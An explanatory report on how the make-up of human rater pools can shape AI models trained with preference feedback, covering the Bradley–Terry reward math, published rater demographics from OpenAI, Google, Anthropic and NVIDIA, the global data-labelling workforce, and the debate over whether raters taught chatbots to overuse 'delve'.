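# Who rates AI outputs, and how raters' backgrounds shape trained models

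## How can the make-up of a rater pool affect a trained model?

Companies that build AI language models pay raters to compare or score the models' answers, or to write example answers of their own. Research papers also call raters annotators, labelers or crowdworkers. Developers then adjust the model so that it produces more of what the raters liked. Raters differ in country, language, age, politics and religion, and on some questions those differences change which answer a person prefers. The make-up of the rater pool, meaning everyone whose judgments enter one dataset, could therefore change how the finished model behaves. Whether it does depends on which stage of training uses the judgments and how the training procedure handles disagreement among raters.

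### Where raters enter training

Training starts without raters. A developer trains a network to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. This model can continue any text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that it also tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful and biased speech.

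The standard example of what comes next is still InstructGPT, an assistant OpenAI made from its base model GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. First, the contractors wrote answers to roughly 13,000 prompts (the requests users type), and OpenAI trained the model to imitate those answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning.

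The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of a further 33,000 prompts. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers gave 36 comparisons. The result is a preference dataset, a collection of prompts with two or more answers each and a record of which answer a rater preferred. OpenAI used this dataset to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, which is higher for answers that raters would probably prefer.

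In the last stage, preference optimization, the assistant wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted the assistant to score higher, with a penalty for differing too much from the model it started as. No person labelled those answers, so the contractors' tastes could affect this stage only through the reward model.

Preference optimization with a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Both methods assume the same formula for how people choose, so most of what follows applies to both.

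Training recipes have grown since 2022. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that starts with about a million fine-tuning examples, most of them written by other models. It then uses about a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on some 10,000 problems with checkable answers. A rater's background has little effect on this last stage, because the answers are right or wrong whoever checks them. Leading models in 2026 go through many more rounds of training. Models also supply some of the preference labels now (AI feedback), and Lambert notes that the exact balance between human and AI labels in the latest systems is unknown. Workers on data platforms still do jobs for Anthropic including preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to a passage from its Claude Opus 4.8 system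 card that ConductAtlas reproduces.

### How disagreement becomes a score

To get from "this rater picked X" to a number, nearly all reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of choice. Lambert derives it in two lines. Give every answer a hidden positive strength, and say that the chance of X beating Y is X's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Now write each strength as e raised to a reward r, which can be any number, and the chance becomes the logistic function of the difference in rewards:

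P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means X wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Adding ten to every reward changes nothing, because only the gap matters. The gap equals the logarithm of the odds that X wins, ln(P / (1 − P)), so anyone who knows how often X wins can calculate the gap that the reward model should learn. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible.

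The formula assumes that a single reward function underlies all the choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as treating raters as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy readings of one common truth. That description is reasonable when a rater misclicks or two answers are about equally good, but it fits poorly when one group reliably prefers X and another reliably prefers Y, because the formula doesn't account for who made each choice.

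*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises American students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid program for low-income students. The reward model has no data on customers' incomes, so it learns that Pell Grant information is unhelpful, and the chatbot stops offering it to the few students who need it.

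A developer also cannot recover the groups from the votes afterwards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a result from Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify the types of rater in a pool. Identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers. InstructGPT's contractors did produce such rankings, but the training formula used each one only as a set of pairs.

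### A worked example

Suppose a pool contains two groups of raters. Group A prefers answer X to answer Y 80% of the time, and group B prefers X 30% of the time. If 70% of the pool belongs to group A, the pool prefers X in 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% of comparisons, and the reward gap is ln(0.65 / 0.35), or +0.62. If the pool is evenly split, it prefers X 55% of the time, and the gap is +0.20. If only 30% of the pool belongs to group A, it prefers X 45% of the time, and the gap is −0.20. The reward model then scores Y above X, even though the answers and each group's preferences are the same. This happens whenever group A makes up less than 40% of the pool.

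Preference optimization can then magnify the gap. In the idealized solution that Halpern and colleagues give, training multiplies the odds of X against Y by e^(β × gap), where β is how hard the training pushes towards reward. (Lambert and many others use the same letter for the weight on the penalty, so that a larger β keeps the model closer to its start.) If the assistant starts out giving X and Y equally often, then with β at 1 it ends up giving X exactly as often as the pool prefers it. With β at 10, even a slight preference in the pool leads the assistant to give the preferred answer almost every time.

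| Group A's share of the pool | Pool prefers X | Reward gap | X's share of answers, β = 1 | X's share of answers, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | +0.62 | 65% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 | 45% | 12% |

Actual training is messier. Most comparisons in the InstructGPT data were labelled by only one contractor each, so the reward model has to learn a 65% split from many similar pairs. Where several raters judge the same pair, many developers keep only the majority's choice. With enough raters per pair, a pool that leans 55 to 45 then produces the same label as one that leans 95 to 5. Reward models may also lose this distinction even when developers keep every label. In tests on MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models trained on every rater's label still scored answers about as far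 apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed. If that holds generally, which side of the tipping point a pool falls on matters more than the gaps in the table suggest.

When there are more than two candidate answers, the scores follow a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in the idealized case, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the other candidates. This rule favors answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable, and critics have long complained that it favors bland options over distinctive ones. Each group's share of the rater pool is in effect its share of the vote, so a developer who dislikes the result can recruit different people or count some votes more heavily (reweighting). The right mix depends on the target population, the group of people whose views the pool should represent.

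MultiPref also contains reversals like the one in the example, but between groups defined by expertise rather than nationality or politics. Two of its four raters per pair are ordinary crowdworkers and two are screened experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, and found that the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Ranking the dataset's six models by the experts' labels and by the crowdworkers' still gave the same order, since an average over thousands of pairs hides many reversals. The match was also partly luck, or at least a result of the gaps between the models' scores. Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one model would move in a ranking of ten. Reward models learn from the individual labels, so the stable ranking is little evidence that they would be unaffected, though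 Jha did not train one to find out.

### What must hold for a pool to leave its mark

The example assumes that four conditions are met. In practice, the make-up of a rater pool affects the trained model only if all four are: groups of raters differ on the question, the answers they choose between let them express that difference, the guidelines (the written instructions on what counts as a good answer) allow them to act on it, and training carries it into the model.

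How far groups differ limits how much the pool's make-up can affect its overall preference. With two groups, that preference moves by the change in group A's share multiplied by the distance between the groups. In the example, the groups are 50 points apart, so cutting group A from 70% to 30% of the pool moves the preference by 20 points. If the groups were five points apart, the same cut would move it by two.

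Studies do find differences between groups of raters, but rarely as clear-cut as 80 against 30. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts, and men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Their agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a rater's group is a weak guide to any single rating. The choice of rater may matter even less for more ordinary requests. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five sets and trained reward models on four sets at a time. The models predicted the choices of the contractors left out 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the contractors whose labels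 they had learned from. But these contractors all came through the same vendors and screening test, so they don't represent the wider public well.

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown, so recruiting a broader pool doesn't help if none of the answers reflects what the added raters want. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, others a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, religious raters pick the best of those, and the dataset doesn't record that they wanted something else. Such gaps were common when the researchers sampled sets of four replies to everyday requests from 21 models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained any reply that leaned towards traditional values.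 Prompting the models to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

Guidelines can also limit the effect of raters' backgrounds by asking raters to apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, a role Coyne calls extension. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned InstructGPT partly to their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and chose contractors partly for agreeing with the researchers' own labels. They also had contractors put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same person could properly prefer different answers at the two stages. Asking raters "Which best fits company policy?" encourages extension, and checking their answers against the designers' own enforces it. If extension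 worked perfectly, it would not matter who the raters were. Asking only "Which answer do you prefer?" lets their backgrounds influence their ratings. Some developers now start from a long written document. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes the later training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as aiming at the values in the model's constitution.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on topics such as immigration and abortion during training. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change, often very early. The researchers concluded that preference optimization on standard datasets usually added little, because the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance. With one algorithm, though, the share of supportive answers on climate change still rose by 27 percentage points. When the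 researchers built preference pairs that differed in stance, preference optimization could reshape the views the model expressed. The fine-tuning answers in these experiments came largely from other models, as they do in Tülu 3, so any human influence at that stage was indirect. The results therefore don't show that people who write example answers have more sway over a model's opinions than people who compare answers.

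Ali and colleagues fine-tuned separate models on equal amounts of feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, then compared how the models behaved. The gaps were 3.4 points for gender, 5.0 for politics and 4.7 for ethnicity, on measures of toxicity or emotional awareness. Each model learned from one group alone, so changing the mix within a shared pool would presumably have a smaller effect.

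## Who were the raters behind the best-known preference datasets?

Developers have published demographic figures for only a few rater pools, and most of the figures date from 2020 to 2022. The models those people rated are long out of use, but developers reused some of the data to train later models. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what AI companies disclose about training models on feedback, notes that Meta built the reward models for Llama 2 partly from comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected and released. A small group of contractors at one company could therefore influence a model at another.

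### OpenAI's first contractors

In 2020, OpenAI trained a model to summarize Reddit posts by having raters pick the better of two summaries. It found the raters through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. OpenAI paid recruits for training and kept those who worked quickly enough and agreed with its researchers often enough. Twenty-one raters filled in a voluntary, anonymous survey. Thirteen were women, nine were White and eighteen had at least an undergraduate degree. The survey's nationality percentages match 20 answers, from nine Americans, six Filipinos and one person each from South Africa, Serbia, Britain, Turkey and India.

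The 40 or so contractors behind InstructGPT also came from Upwork and Scale. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who would notice when an answer might offend a particular group, but say they couldn't hire by demographic traits for legal reasons. Instead, they asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech about. They considered the answers along with candidates' results on tests of flagging sensitive text, ranking answers and writing replies to delicate prompts. The cutoffs were flexible, at roughly 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and ranking, and 6 out of 7 for writing.

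Nineteen people, about half the pool, answered InstructGPT's demographic survey. Its best-known result is that respondents were 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American and 5% from each of seven other countries. These numbers fit 18 answers (four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and seven others), so each person accounts for 5.6 percentage points. The contractors who didn't answer add even more uncertainty. If the pool had exactly 40 members, 22 nationalities are unknown, and the true Filipino share could have been anything from 10% (4 of 40) to 65% (26 of 40). Neither extreme is likely, but most shares in between are consistent with the survey.

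Ten of the 19 respondents (53%) chose "Southeast Asian" as their ethnicity, although only four gave a Southeast Asian nationality. The published list of answers has no South Asian category, so the Bangladeshis and the one Indian probably picked the nearest option. Ouyang and colleagues describe the pool as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, but Americans and Filipinos together account for only seven of the 18 nationality answers. Chalkidis gives 53% as the share of contractors based in Southeast Asia, but the published survey has no question about where people lived.

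The share of American raters fell from 45% in 2020 to 17% in 2022, a drop from nine people to three. OpenAI may have been moving this work abroad, but the numbers are too small to show it.

### American crowdworkers at Google and Anthropic

Google's LaMDA, a chatbot model from 2022, was trained on data from people in the United States. Raters judged each response separately instead of choosing between two, so the result isn't strictly a preference dataset. Google published figures for two groups. The first group, a mix of employees, volunteers and crowdworkers, had conversations with LaMDA, some of them deliberately provocative. This group was 60% male and 62% White, and 44% had a graduate or professional degree. The second group, 116 crowdworkers from a vendor, labeled LaMDA's responses as safe or unsafe, with three people judging each response.

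The second group, which provided the safety labels, was much more mixed: 41% White, 27% Black, 15% Hispanic and 13% American Indian or Alaska Native (people could choose more than one). The Black and Native American shares are well above those in the US population. Google tried to recruit what it called a representative set of voices, but warned that its workers might not reflect LaMDA's users, partly because so many were aged 25 to 34.

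Anthropic's figures also cover two groups of workers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of about 160,000 comparisons. Around 30 "select" workers received the high-priority tasks, and the number people usually repeat describes this smaller group. Roughly half of them came from Upwork and half from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. A larger group of general MTurk workers worked less regularly and mostly did red-teaming, which meant trying to provoke the model into harmful answers.

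Of the 28 select workers who answered the survey, 19 were White, which gives the familiar 68%. Of the 115 general workers who answered, 94 (82%) were White. The share across both groups was 79%. Each group had one Hispanic respondent, although Hispanic people make up nearly a fifth of the US population. None of the select respondents was 55 or older.

These percentages don't show each group's share of the labels, because some people did far more work than others. At an early stage, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. Among the select workers, those from MTurk usually supplied 80 to 85% of each week's comparisons, though they made up about half the group.

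Chalkidis describes the whole pool as US-based. Bai and colleagues say this only of the MTurk workers, who made up most of the pool, and their account of hiring doesn't give a location for the people from Upwork. They chose US-based MTurk workers after trying the platform's general and international workforce and finding the data considerably worse, a judgment they based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study.

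Anthropic picked its select MTurk workers from the most prolific ones, mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't screen them for agreement with its researchers, who later found that they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. Anthropic largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so their backgrounds could affect the ratings more than they could have under detailed guidelines. Choosing people by their writing may also have favored the better educated. Among the select workers, 71% had a college degree, compared with 64% of the general workers, but the select group had only 28 people, so the gap could easily be chance.

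### Hiring for languages and skills

More recent projects have recruited raters for what they know. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, needed speakers of many languages for its Aya project. *Aya Dataset* (2024) describes the people who corrected a machine-translated set of test prompts, work that did not go into a reward model. They had to report native or professional command of the language, and Cohere paid them 30 Canadian dollars an hour. The paper describes them as diverse in class, career, education, gender and sexuality, but Cohere never formally asked about these traits and relied on what people happened to mention, so readers have no figures to check the claim against.

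NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference is a much larger project and a true preference dataset. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report more than 6,400 raters and 40,476 comparisons, which they split into general, science and technology (STEM), coding and multilingual tasks. Scale AI managed the raters for the first three, and a company called Translated managed the multilingual ones. STEM raters needed a relevant degree, coding raters needed experience as software engineers, and multilingual raters needed fluency in the language. The countries they worked from differ sharply between tasks:

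| Raters' location | General | STEM | Coding | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 57.3% | 58.9% | 25.3% | 5.6% |
| United Kingdom | 16.9% | 17.0% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| Canada | 10.8% | 10.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| India | 2.8% | 2.5% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| Egypt | 0% | 0% | 15.4% | 0% |
| China | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.9% |
| South Korea | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.1% |

(0% means none or fewer than 0.05%. The UK's multilingual figure adds two entries that NVIDIA lists separately, under the codes GB and UK.)

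Five English-speaking countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) supplied 89% of the general raters. If everyone within a task type did the same amount of work, Americans would account for about 40% of the whole dataset. A developer who trained only on the general portion would have a far less international pool of raters than you would expect from the headline figure of 77 countries and regions. The count of 77 is also slightly too high, because the list has two codes each for Greece and the United Kingdom.

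The multilingual raters gave milder judgments than the others, more often calling one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two vendors may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, were easier and led to answers with less difference between them. But the coding prompts came from the same collection, and the coding raters' judgments were about as strong as the general raters', so the age of the prompts is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Because the multilingual raters differed from the others in vendor, language and country, the published breakdown can't show whether the cause was culture or something else.

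NVIDIA's quality control probably also removed some of the disagreement that a wide pool of raters would bring. Three to five people rated each pair of answers. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most closely and discarded the pair if those three were still far apart. It filtered out unsafe content, including answers with biases and stereotypes, and had raters skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice. These steps are sensible for choosing the better piece of code, but they make the dataset a poor place to look for differences in values, regardless of how many countries its raters came from.

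### What the surveys leave out

The published figures line up only roughly, because each developer asked its own questions:

| Pool | People counted | One person is worth | Country | Women | Under 35 | White | College degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization (2020) | 21 | 4.8 points | 45% American, 30% Filipino | 62% | not reported (43% under 30) | 43% | 86% |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 19 of about 40 | 5.3 points | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | 44% | 74% | 32% | 89% |
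| LaMDA safety raters (2022) | 116 | 0.9 points | all in the US | 46% | 45% | 41% | 77% |
| Anthropic, select workers (2022) | 28 of about 30 | 3.6 points | MTurk half in the US, Upwork half not reported | 46% | 46% | 68% | 71% |
| Anthropic, general workers (2022) | 115 | 0.9 points | all in the US | 52% | 25% | 82% | 64% |
| Aya test-set editors (2024) | no formal survey | – | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
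| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | over 6,400, location only | under 0.1 points | varies by task | not reported | not reported | not reported | required for STEM, otherwise not reported |

(For nationality, where one person fewer answered, each answer is worth 5.0 points in the summarization survey and 5.6 in InstructGPT's. LaMDA's college figure includes two-year associate degrees.)

The table has no columns for politics, religion, income or first language because none of these developers published figures for them. The closest figure to one on religion is for LaMDA's conversation group, 2% of whom gave their ethnicity as Jewish. Reluctance to ask personal questions can't fully explain the gaps, since Google and Anthropic both asked about disability and sexual orientation.

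Nobody can say whether the InstructGPT or Anthropic raters leaned left or right. The American raters' youth and education might suggest a lean to the left, but that would be guessing about a few dozen people from national averages. This gap matters because, in experiments by Ali and colleagues, raters' politics affected the trained models about as much as their ethnicity did.

Researchers who study annotation tend to record the same limited set of traits. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which assesses how language technology papers report their annotators, describes its own twelve annotators by academic rank, gender, country of origin, fluency in English and workplace. But a few academic datasets, such as PRISM, link each rating to a detailed profile of the rater.

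The OpenAI and Anthropic surveys were anonymous, so the demographic answers can't be linked to the ratings. Anonymity protected the workers, some of whom might have feared for their jobs. But it also means no one can find out which comparisons the four Bangladeshi contractors made for InstructGPT, or whether they chose differently from the three Americans. A developer who reuses Anthropic's data also can't give more weight to the ratings of the few Hispanic workers who took part.

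### What developers disclose now

Since 2022, the major developers have disclosed much less about their raters. Chalkidis checked the documentation of six model series (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) against ten questions, including how the company hired, selected and prepared its raters. The survey covers models up to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Only the InstructGPT and Anthropic papers from 2022 gave any rater demographics.

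Chalkidis found nothing further on who the raters were for GPT-4 and its successors. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 and said it tested the people who wrote its example answers on grammar, reading and sensitivity. It didn't give the number of raters or their backgrounds, and its reports on Llama 3 and 4 added nothing about them. Google's report on the first Gemini models mentions considering diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but doesn't specify whether those include collecting preferences. The documents on Gemma and Qwen don't cover hiring.

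Anthropic has disclosed a little more about what raters do, though not about who they are. In its 2024 documentation for Claude 3, the company said that outside platforms engage and manage the people who choose between outputs, evaluate them and try to break the models' safeguards. The 2025 documentation for Claude 4 included a similar statement, and the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions the same kinds of jobs.

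Chalkidis suggests several explanations for the decline, including that newer reports concentrate on reasoning and on models that use tools, that methods for collecting human feedback may have changed too little to be worth describing again, and that AI feedback has replaced much of the human labeling. The missing demographics would matter less than they did in 2022 if AI feedback were the main reason, but Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, some directly and some through vendors.

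Developers that hire raters through vendors may not have much demographic information themselves. NVIDIA hired all its raters through vendors but still published a country breakdown for each type of task.

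## Where do AI data workers live, and does it show in how models write?

Most developers don't publish where their raters live, so the best evidence comes from research on a much larger group that sociologists call data workers. These workers prepare material for training AI systems, check what the systems produce, and sometimes do by hand what the software can't. Some rate a chatbot's answers, but others trace hair and lips in photographs or read sentences aloud for a voice assistant, so a country could have many data workers and few raters.

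### How many there are, and in which countries

Estimates of the number of AI data workers are very uncertain. Datta, Rong and colleagues (2023), in the World Bank study *Working Without Borders*, estimate that there are between 154 million and 435 million online gig workers, and warn that no reliable data sources exist. Their range includes designers, programmers and other freelancers whose work may not involve AI. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, in Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South*, puts the number of data workers alone at more than 160 million. That is higher than the World Bank's lower estimate for all online gig workers, so the two can't be counting the same thing. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, point out that the World Bank's research mixes data work with other remote jobs, as does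 the Online Labour Index, a widely used academic tracker.

The regional figures have the same problem. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* slides place 179 million of the 435 million in East Asia and the Pacific, 77 million in South Asia, 46 million in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 21 million (about 5%) in sub-Saharan Africa. Unless data work is far more concentrated in Africa than other online work is, Africans are a small minority of data workers.

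The evidence for individual countries ranges from surveys to impressions. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) estimates that nearly 200,000 people in the United States earned money from annotation in 2024. The estimate relies partly on data from Scale AI, a large labeling company that also hosts the report. In Venezuela, large numbers of people joined international platforms after the economy collapsed in the mid-2010s, and Tubaro and colleagues cite research showing that some platforms' workforces were nearly 75% Venezuelan. UNDP's *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia* (2025) reports that India, Bangladesh and Pakistan account for a significant share of the Online Labour Index, but the index covers all online work, not just data work.

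It is harder to measure how many data workers live in Kenya and the Philippines. Based on conversations in Nairobi, Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that data labelers make up a significant part of Kenya's tech workforce. InstructGPT's labeler survey had only four Filipino respondents, too few to reveal much about the Philippines.

### How the work reaches them

AI companies usually buy this work from labeling firms. *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (Brown University, 2026) describes a map by student Cunyan Ma that connects 13 such firms to 141 corporate customers and to worker sites in 31 countries. Ma uses the firms' delivery centers as a stand-in for where workers live, so the map probably misses many people who work from home.

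Some firms run offices for data workers, such as Sama, which has an office in Nairobi and has had contracts with Meta and OpenAI. But most data workers in lower-income countries find tasks through platforms such as Appen, Microworkers and Clickworker, according to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026). Recruiters can also act as intermediaries. In *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, Dzieza (2026) follows a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who answered a LinkedIn advertisement from Crossing Hurdles. It led her to Mercor, a firm that sells training data. Mercor put her on a project for a customer that managers called only "the client", and she never learned whose model she was training.

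Low wages explain much of where AI data workers live. Tubaro and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which workers on the same international platforms earned an average of $4.70 an hour in North America and $1.33 in Africa. Governments also compete for the jobs. According to Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Kenyan officials celebrated a $10 million pledge, with 2,000 new jobs, from an outsourcing company based in the Philippines.

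Customers choose workers by language and country as well as cost, and often reserve the best-paid tasks for North Americans. Anthropic similarly limited its MTurk hiring to people in the United States. Judging English prose requires good English, so this work probably goes to Kenya, India and the Philippines more readily than to Venezuela, regardless of how much data work each country does overall. Time zones should matter less than they do for call centers, since most rating tasks don't involve talking to anyone.

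### The move toward paid specialists

During 2025 and 2026, AI companies spent heavily on professionals, many of them in richer countries. According to Dzieza, this was because chatbots trained on general ratings had become good at sounding clever but weren't reliable enough for serious work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can run code and check the result. Most other jobs have no such test, so developers began paying people who do them to create one. On Katya's first project, hundreds of people wrote questions that a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed checklist, called a rubric, of what made the answer good.

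Bankers, lawyers, programmers and journalists now find this work through companies such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, and it can pay $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of over $130 each per day. Meanwhile, some general work has disappeared. xAI laid off 500 generalist annotators in favor of specialized "AI tutors", according to Contours' *Jack of All Trades, Master of None*, and Tech Jack Solutions reports that Sama dismissed more than 1,000 workers, who weren't necessarily rating chatbots.

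Sources disagree about how much the workforce as a whole has changed. Perrigo (2025), in *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, rejects the idea that low-paid digital labor is disappearing. Reporters for the Pulitzer Center analyzed thousands of job postings from Mindrift, which advertises for skilled AI tutors, and concluded that little had changed. The postings didn't promise work and mainly helped the company win contracts, so counting them would exaggerate the shift toward skilled workers. Moving work to the United States doesn't always mean hiring specialists either. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 2025) reports a median wage of $15 an hour in a survey of 160 American data workers.

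The shift also affects who judges ordinary answers, because the new workforce handles general work as well as specialist subjects like law and medicine. Oxford Economics surveyed 914 Americans who work on Outlier, Scale AI's platform. About half worked mainly on language, creative writing or general projects, while 15% worked mainly on biology, mathematics or coding. Among all respondents, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the US workforce. About two-thirds were White and 58% were women. The survey covered only people in the United States, so it can't show how much of Outlier's work Americans do.

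The high level of education isn't new, since 89% of InstructGPT's respondents also had degrees. Nationality changes more when work moves from a general pool like InstructGPT's to Outlier's American workforce. A joke or a letter of condolence that a Filipino graduate might once have judged now goes to an American one. Country of residence can also mislead, because a rater living in Europe may have grown up somewhere else. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports that a survey of more than 5,000 platform workers in Europe found many highly educated people who were migrants or had caring responsibilities.

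Hiring by credentials makes sense for questions with expert answers. A lawyer is better than most people at judging a contract, but has no special authority on how a chatbot should talk about grief or immigration. Katya's second job for Mercor involved questions without expert answers. She rated real chatbot conversations, many apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practicing English. Among other things, she decided whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate, so the ratings didn't include the learners' own view of it.

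### Did African English teach chatbots to "delve"?

By early 2024, readers had noticed that ChatGPT used certain words, above all "delve", far more often than people do. That April, the journalist Alex Hern argued in the Guardian that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and that African workers had passed it on through the example answers they wrote. In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) objects that this claim rests on attitudes toward African English and lacks support from actual usage.

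In a large collection of online news from many countries, Ugwuanyi found that "delve into" was most frequent in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and that Nigeria and Ghana weren't at the top. This makes it hard to call "delve" distinctively Nigerian, but it doesn't quite refute Hern, because Nigeria could still rank above Britain and the United States. The ranking may also include chatbot-written text. Across the whole collection, the phrase never exceeded 1.7 uses per million words from 2018 to 2022, then rose to 4.7 in 2023.

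Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, had earlier searched the International Corpus of English, which holds samples of English from different countries. They found no variety in which the words ChatGPT overuses were especially common. But most of the samples contain only about a million words. "Delve" appears roughly twice per million words in ordinary news text, so a sample might contain a couple of examples or none. The search could easily have missed a country that used the word twice as often as its neighbors.

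It's also unclear how much African workers influenced ChatGPT's wording. None of the three largest groups in InstructGPT's survey was African. OpenAI's best-known African contractor was Sama, in Kenya rather than Nigeria. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Sama's workers helped make ChatGPT less toxic by labeling harmful text, a task that gives workers little chance to favor one synonym over another. Other Africans may have written or ranked answers without any public record, but guidelines could have limited their influence too. Ugwuanyi cites a 2022 study of annotators in six countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, who felt constrained by strict quality rules based on Western norms.

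Juzek and Ward's 2024 study also looked for other causes. They identified 21 words that had become suddenly more common in biomedical abstracts without an obvious reason, and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. These words are rare in the kinds of text a model learns from before tuning, which makes that text an unlikely source of the habit. Their figures for five of the words, in uses per million words, show how large the differences are:

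| Word | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | Biomedical abstracts | Mostly news | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183 | 23 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| underscores | 60 | 1,049 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| intricate | 163 | 316 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| emphasizing | 138 | 368 | 9.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| showcases | 29 | 4 | 1.1 | 4.7 | 1.5 |

The favored words changed from one model to the next. "Delves" fell by almost 90%, while "underscores" became 17 times as common. A single dialect doesn't easily explain both changes. OpenAI may have deliberately corrected for "delve", raters may have grown tired of it, or the difference may partly reflect how the researchers ran the test.

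The researchers then asked 201 people in India to choose between scientific abstracts that ChatGPT had rewritten with and without the 21 words. They showed no significant preference overall, but when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they preferred the version without it. This preference fits poorly with the idea that people favor words familiar from their own English, since India was among the places where Ugwuanyi found "delve into" most often. But Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. Forcing ChatGPT to include particular words had also made some abstracts worse.

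### A larger test, mostly with African participants

In their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward used Llama 3.2 because Meta releases both the base model and a tuned version. They gave each one the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and had it write the rest. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, against 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 125 times against 4. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used all but one of them more often than the original human-written halves did. A few words made the list by accident, such as "radar", which was there because several of the abstracts were about radar.

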